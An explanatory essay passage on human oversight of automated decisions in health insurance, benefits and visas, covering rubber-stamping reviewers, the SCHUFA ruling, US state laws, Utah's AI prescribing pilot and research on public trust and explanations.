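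As with nH Predict, the *overturn rate*, the share of appeals that succeed, is less useful. Even careful reviewers can have a high one. Stanford Health Policy reports that private Medicare plans reverse 82% of the refusals that patients appeal. The careful reviewers in the invented office would have an overturn rate of 83% if 24 wrongly refused patients and only five others appealed. The number of successful appeals per 1,000 refusals is a better measure. It would be about 5 for the careful reviewers and 27 for the others, as long as wrongly refused patients are equally likely to appeal in both cases.

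Staff can wrongly refuse applications even when they are not rubber-stamping a software recommendation. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of food stamp refusals in the United States are incorrect. An office therefore needs to know how often its staff were wrong before it introduced the software, or it may blame the software for errors they were already making.

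### How an office can get better reviews

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies for rubber-stamping. An office can make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation, require a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and limit workloads so reviewers have time to think. It can also audit a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the software.

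Hiding the recommendation is difficult when the software only approves, because a reviewer knows that it flagged every file on her desk. The office could disguise the flagged files by mixing in some that the software would have approved, as Canada does in its blind test of visitor visas. The invented office could use the 50 approved files a week that it needs to recheck for drift anyway. Added to the 168 or so that the model flags, they would make up about 23% of each reviewer's pile.

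A warning about particular cases may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors considered six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice contained serious errors in three. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its answer to each case, based on the judgement of three other AI models. These doctors reasoned significantly better than the others. But a reviewer may come to trust the green light just as she used to trust the advice. If the models all miss the same error, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong.

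Green wants to put the burden on the agency rather than the reviewer. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The test with false flags could serve as such evidence. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not start without approval. This process would be slow, but it would prevent an agency from answering every objection by promising that a human makes the final decision.

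### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an office to avoid this rule by having a person sign each refusal.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company outlined the method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score because it had not calculated it.

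The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the referring German court, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court reasoned that if only the lender were treated as making a decision, there would be a gap in the law, because the lender would not have the information held by the company that produced the score.

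Under the ruling, a firm or public body can still rely on such a score if it needs the decision for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if the law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. The person then has further rights, including a right to an explanation, which the Court later described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Suppose the invented office got its flags from a contractor in the EU. If reviewers refused 90% of flagged requests, a patient could argue that the flag was the real decision and demand an explanation from the contractor. Her argument would be much weaker if they refused 51%. The Court did not say how often a person must follow a score before that person "draws strongly" on it. Because the figures that reveal rubber-stamping could become evidence in court, an office may be tempted not to collect them.

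The case involved two companies, and it is less clear how the ruling applies when one office both produces the score and reviews it. European data protection authorities had already advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. An office whose reviewers sign whatever the software proposes would struggle to meet that standard.

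### American laws against refusals by AI

Several US states have written the approve-only rule into health insurance law. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to review treatment requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. Regulators may also inspect the software. Texas went further with Senate Bill 815, which since September 2025 has prohibited the use of an automated system to refuse treatment as not medically necessary, "wholly or partly". Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement.

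The scope of "partly" in the Texas law is unclear. If software flags a request and a doctor then refuses it, the insurer can say that the doctor made the whole decision, even though the request would not have reached the doctor without the flag. A regulator enforcing the law strictly would have to find out what the doctor saw and whether she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

These laws also exclude many patients. States generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through their work. Private Medicare plans follow federal rules. A 2023 rule allows these plans to use algorithms only if they consider the individual patient's circumstances, have a qualified clinician review the decision and disclose their internal criteria. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of work by the law professor Jennifer Oliva,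 the rule doesn't specify how independent the clinician must be. Stanford Health Policy notes that insurers' reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to question an AI's recommendation, and a law that requires a clinician's signature doesn't provide them.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing the opposite arrangement, in which people check approvals and the checks become lighter over time. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a state-approved pilot began on 5 October 2026 that lets AI from the company Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

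Nolla's software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the doctors' role changes as more patients use it:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

A wrongful approval could hurt the patient, so it makes sense to begin by reviewing every prescription. The short list limits the possible harm, and later reviews take less work because the company has evidence from earlier ones.

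However, the first stages provide limited evidence. If physicians would notice every mistake and find none in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If they see the AI's choice first and catch only half of its mistakes, this upper limit rises to 6%. Finding no mistakes across all 500 patients would lower these limits to 0.6% and 1.2%. But if one patient in 1,000 receives a harmful prescription, there is only about a 39% chance that the first 500 will include such a patient.

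Utah could learn more from the same number of reviews by having a second physician prescribe for some patients without seeing the AI's choice. It could also base each relaxation of review on the number of errors found instead of the number of patients treated. The weekly sample would also need to include patients the software turned away, because a physician who checks only prescriptions will not discover which patients were wrongly refused.

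## What opacity does to public trust

*Trust* is people's willingness to depend on a system because they expect it to treat them well. *Trustworthiness* is whether the system deserves that trust, which depends on how often it is wrong, how much harm its mistakes do and whether anyone corrects them. The two can differ. Patients might refuse to use Utah's prescribing software even if it rarely makes mistakes, or they might love it even if it makes mistakes they never notice. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but somebody has to recheck decisions to measure trustworthiness. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that studies of automated decisions often define trust incompletely or not at all.

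### How misplaced trust weakens oversight

An office learns about many of its mistakes from people who complain. When the invented office's reviewers confirm 90% of flags, it loses about 214 appeals a year. If it rewrote its refusal letter to sound fairer and only half as many patients appealed, it would lose about 107 appeals while wrongly refusing just as many patients. A survey would probably show more trust too, so the office would appear to have improved on both measures.

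Too little trust also does harm. A patient who assumes the office refuses everybody may never ask for an injection she is entitled to. The office should therefore want trust to rise when its decisions get better and fall when they get worse. Opacity makes this difficult, because people who can't see how a system works have to judge it by something else, such as the tone of a letter or whether they got what they asked for.

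### Publishing the algorithm or explaining the decision

According to procedural fairness theory, people judge a decision partly by how an office reached it, so an opaque system should lose trust even when its decisions are right. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested this with two invented decisions: a visa refusal, where the official had little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official had a lot. The experiments compared *accessibility* (whether outsiders can access the algorithm) with *explainability* (whether people can learn why it produced its result).

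Explanations affected trust more than access did. This is plausible, since a stated reason is more useful to a refused traveller, who can respond to it, than source code. Part of the effect carried over to trust in the human official. But the results were not consistent across the two decisions, so an explanation that reassures a visa applicant may not reassure somebody accused of fraud. Canada's visitor visas are also a poor match for the visa scenario, because Canadian officers have a good deal of discretion.

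Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025. According to FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an atlas of replications, explanations again increased trust, but so did access to the algorithm. The case for explaining decisions is therefore stronger than the case against publishing algorithms.

People may care even more about whether somebody has to answer for the decision. *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?* (Li and Sun, 2025) reports two survey experiments in which accountability influenced trust in both the algorithm and the officials more than access did. The effect of accountability on trust in the algorithm also depended on how risky the decision was.

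None of this shows that explanations help people tell good systems from bad ones. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports two experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to make recommendations to the public. In the first, with 717 people, some read about the procedure, some read the reasons for the recommendation and some read both. Every kind of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions on how people could get the result they wanted, much like telling the patient to complete a sixth week of physiotherapy. The researchers concluded that explanations in any form strengthen trust.

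That conclusion might please a police force, but it should slightly worry an auditor, because if any explanation increases trust, a misleading one might too, including one that hides a model's use of race from the people checking it. To test whether explanations help people judge recommendations, researchers could give half the participants correct recommendations and half wrong ones. Suppose 50% of people trust each kind without an explanation. An explanation that raises both figures to 65% has only made people easier to persuade, while one that raises trust in the correct recommendations to 65% and lowers trust in the wrong ones to 35% has helped people judge.

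### How much depends on winning

People who get what they want tend to approve of the system that gave it to them. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) asked 929 adults in Germany to try a fictional AI that allocated tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences for all four but received their preferred option in only two. Before seeing the results, a third of them saw no explanation, a third read a short list of the factors the AI considered, and a third got a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network.

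Winning or losing was by far the strongest influence on trust. It also strongly affected how fair people thought the procedure was, although the procedure was the same either way. The amount of explanation seemed to make no difference, even to people who had lost. The researchers had expected the short explanation to work best and to matter most after a loss.

This need not contradict the earlier experiments. Participants in those experiments read a general description of the process before they knew the result, so those who lost were not told why. The evidence for "no effect" is also a little weaker than it looks. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with the effect and one without it. They kept their software's default assumptions about how large an effect might be, and very vague assumptions favour "no effect". The experiments could therefore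 have missed a small benefit from explanations.

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, found much the same with real decisions. They studied 329 students in 39 courses at a German university who needed topics for presentations or projects. Every course used the same allocation procedure, but some students were told that their lecturer had made the decision and others that an AI had. This made no difference to their trust, and neither did telling them that the process was fair. Students who liked their topic trusted the process more. However, the researchers did not assign good and bad topics at random, so students who already trusted the process may have been more inclined to like their topic.

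Esch, Fares and colleagues think their results support wider use of AI for such allocations. The results do suggest that students wouldn't mind, but getting a disappointing seminar topic is much less serious than being refused treatment. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes research in which people judged algorithms and humans about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought algorithms less fair at tasks such as hiring. In the garden-plot experiment, too, people trusted the AI more when they considered the task mechanical.

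If outcomes affect trust this much, an office can't use a trust survey to compare two systems. Suppose 80% of the patients the invented office approves say they trust it, compared with 30% of those it refuses.

| System | Patients refused | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Patients who trust the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, careful reviewers | 4,425 | 1,425 | 2,000 | 77.8% |
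| Learned model, careful reviewers | 4,475 | 475 | 1,000 | 77.8% |
| Learned model, reviewers who confirm 90% of flags | 7,875 | 4,275 | 1,400 | 76.1% |
| Approving everybody | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 80.0% |

The learned model with careful reviewers makes less than half as many mistakes as the rules, yet trust stays the same because the office refuses about as many people. When the reviewers become careless, the office wrongly refuses 3,800 more patients, but trust falls by less than two percentage points. Trust would be highest if the office approved everyone without checking. The survey would be more informative if the office compared people who received the same result, for example by asking only refused patients whether they understood the reason.

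Measured trust also depends on whom researchers ask. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about AI in decisions on social benefits. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers rewarded them for a realistic answer. An official who has never claimed a benefit could easily make the same mistake, and a survey of the general public would not reveal the mistake, because recipients make up only part of the sample.

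### What Canadian visa applicants discuss online

Experiments with invented decisions also miss the months that real applicants spend guessing. To study this period, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada, posted between June 2021 and September 2025. Software sorted the posts into 42 topics. Only three were specifically about visitor visas: reasons for refusal, waiting times, and when and how to apply. These three contained about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160, which the researchers analysed closely and compared with the department's documents. They describe three *asymmetries*, or gaps between how the system works on paper and how applicants experience it.

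The *epistemic* asymmetry is that the department knows how it sorts and decides applications, while applicants have to guess. One forum post concerns a traveller who only wanted to change planes in Canada during a layover of about four hours. He had reported C$1,500 for the stay, but the refusal letter called his finances "insufficient". His friend asked the forum, "Is this not enough?" Other users typically advise applicants to prove they own property, include an employer's letter granting leave, and avoid any hint that they might want to stay.

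Applicants face the same formal rules from very different positions, which creates a *jurisdictional* asymmetry. They ask each other whether their passport, their visa office or an existing US visa will affect the result. The department told New Canadian Media that officers assess everyone fairly, whatever their country of origin. But in 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was one factor in the low approval rates for study permits among French-speaking Africans. No comparable independent review has examined whether the visa sorting system has uneven effects, so applicants can't find out whether their suspicions are right.

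The *temporal-relational* asymmetry concerns waiting and the people it affects. The department's impact assessment calls the system's effects moderate and reversible. One pregnant woman on the forums wanted her parents with her for a birth due in November, but officers had already refused them once. If they were approved only after the birth, they would still have missed it. Another user saw the official waiting-time estimate rise from about 210 days to more than 390.

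Only people inside the government can read the department's decision tree, because the department keeps the rules secret. Applicants see only a delay or a letter. According to Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer who spoke to New Canadian Media, applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified their file. Even the records they can request contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a part. A readable model helps the public only if the office using it lets outsiders read it or turns its logic into reasons applicants can understand.

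Much of the confusion would remain without machine learning. An officer, not the software, refused the traveller with the layover. Das and colleagues acknowledge that applicants rarely discuss the algorithm itself. Lawyers also complain about generic refusals in connection with Chinook, a separate Excel-based tool that condenses files for officers and that the department says is not AI and makes no decisions. An officer could have told the traveller how much money he needed without publishing any of the decision tree's rules.

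Secrecy may encourage some of the behaviour that the department wants to prevent. Das and colleagues suggest that applicants who guess at hidden criteria may present themselves strategically or misrepresent facts, which would give officers more to check and make later applicants wait longer. People with unusual circumstances would also get less help from a forum, because few others have had a similar case. Both effects are plausible, but the study did not measure them.

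Forum posts are not a representative sample of applicants, and Das and colleagues do not treat them as one. Applicants who get a visa in two weeks have little reason to ask for advice on a forum. The researchers also couldn't recover deleted posts, which may have described some of the most sensitive cases. The posts are good evidence of what confuses some applicants, but they can't show how common the confusion is or how much trust the department loses because of it.

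### Trust after known failures

Very few published studies seem to have measured public trust before and after an opaque system failed, so it is hard to say how Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal affected trust. The Dutch government's resignation over the scandal in 2021 shows how serious the political damage was, but we can't infer from it how far trust fell, or whether people blamed the software, the tax officials or the ministers.

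National surveys are badly suited to measuring how a failure like Robodebt changes trust among the people it affects. The Australian scheme produced unlawful claims against about 433,000 people, in a country with roughly 20 million adults. A random sample of 1,000 adults would include about 22 of them, and an estimate of trust based on 22 people could be wrong by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Researchers would need to survey many benefit recipients, starting before anyone knew about the failure.

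They would also need a comparison group. Suppose trust in the benefits agency fell from 50% to 35% among recipients, and from 60% to 55% among everyone else. Some of the fall among recipients might reflect a recession or an unpopular government, which would affect the others too. If trust would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the failure, then the failure reduced trust among recipients by about 10 percentage points, on top of any reduction it caused among everyone else. The American and British surveys can't provide such an estimate. Benefit recipients there may be sceptical because of past failures, or they may have been sceptical before them.

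It is also unclear whether refunds and apologies restore trust. Li and Sun found that people responded to accountability, which gives some reason to hope so, but reading about an accountable office is very different from getting money back after years of dispute.

### What the studies mean by "AI"

Even good measurements of trust can be hard to apply if nobody knows which kind of system people were judging. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 of the most cited papers on AI in public administration and digital government, all published between 2019 and 2025. They looked for three faults:

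- In 50 papers (55%), they could not tell which of their five types of system the researchers had studied.
- In 31%, the researchers justified their work with one type of system and then studied another, in a way that affected the argument. An example would be to open with the dangers of black boxes and then study a calculator that applies written rules.
- In 41%, at least one conclusion went further than the system studied could support.

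These figures are probably low. A second researcher checked every fault the first had found and rejected 20 of 148 passages, but could not add any that the first had missed. On the other hand, a single faulty claim counted against a whole paper, and the most cited papers may differ from the rest of the field.

The review most weakens any claim that the public trusts learned models less than written rules, because participants who read only that "AI" or "an algorithm" made a decision may picture anything from a checklist to a chatbot. The German experiments on garden plots and seminar topics have the same problem, since both told people about an "AI" and neither compared a learned model with rules that officials had written. Direct comparisons are scarce. Rystrøm and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Wang and others (not the critics of predictive optimisation) that compared "rule-driven"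 with "data-driven" decisions. In a 2025 study, Wang's group dropped the distinction and drew conclusions about "algorithmic" decisions in general.

Claims that explanations will restore trust also need more care. People might put equal trust in a hand-written rule, a post-hoc explanation of a black box and a language model's account of its own reasoning, although only the rule is certain to have produced the result. An experiment that doesn't specify the type of system can't show which explanations people were right to trust.

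The finding that people trust a system more when it decides in their favour is less vulnerable, because participants' results varied while the description of the system stayed the same. Studies of how people react to the word "AI" can also be sound, as Rystrøm and colleagues accept, if their conclusions are limited to reactions to the word.

To test whether machine learning itself reduces trust in an office, researchers could show people the same refusal with the same stated reason. They would tell some people that officials wrote the rule behind it, others that a computer derived the rule from past cases, and others that an official decided without software. They would then repeat the experiment with approvals, and with refusals that give no reason. If trust changed only when the reason was missing, an office could keep its learned model and concentrate on giving better reasons, though it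 would still have to make sure they were true.
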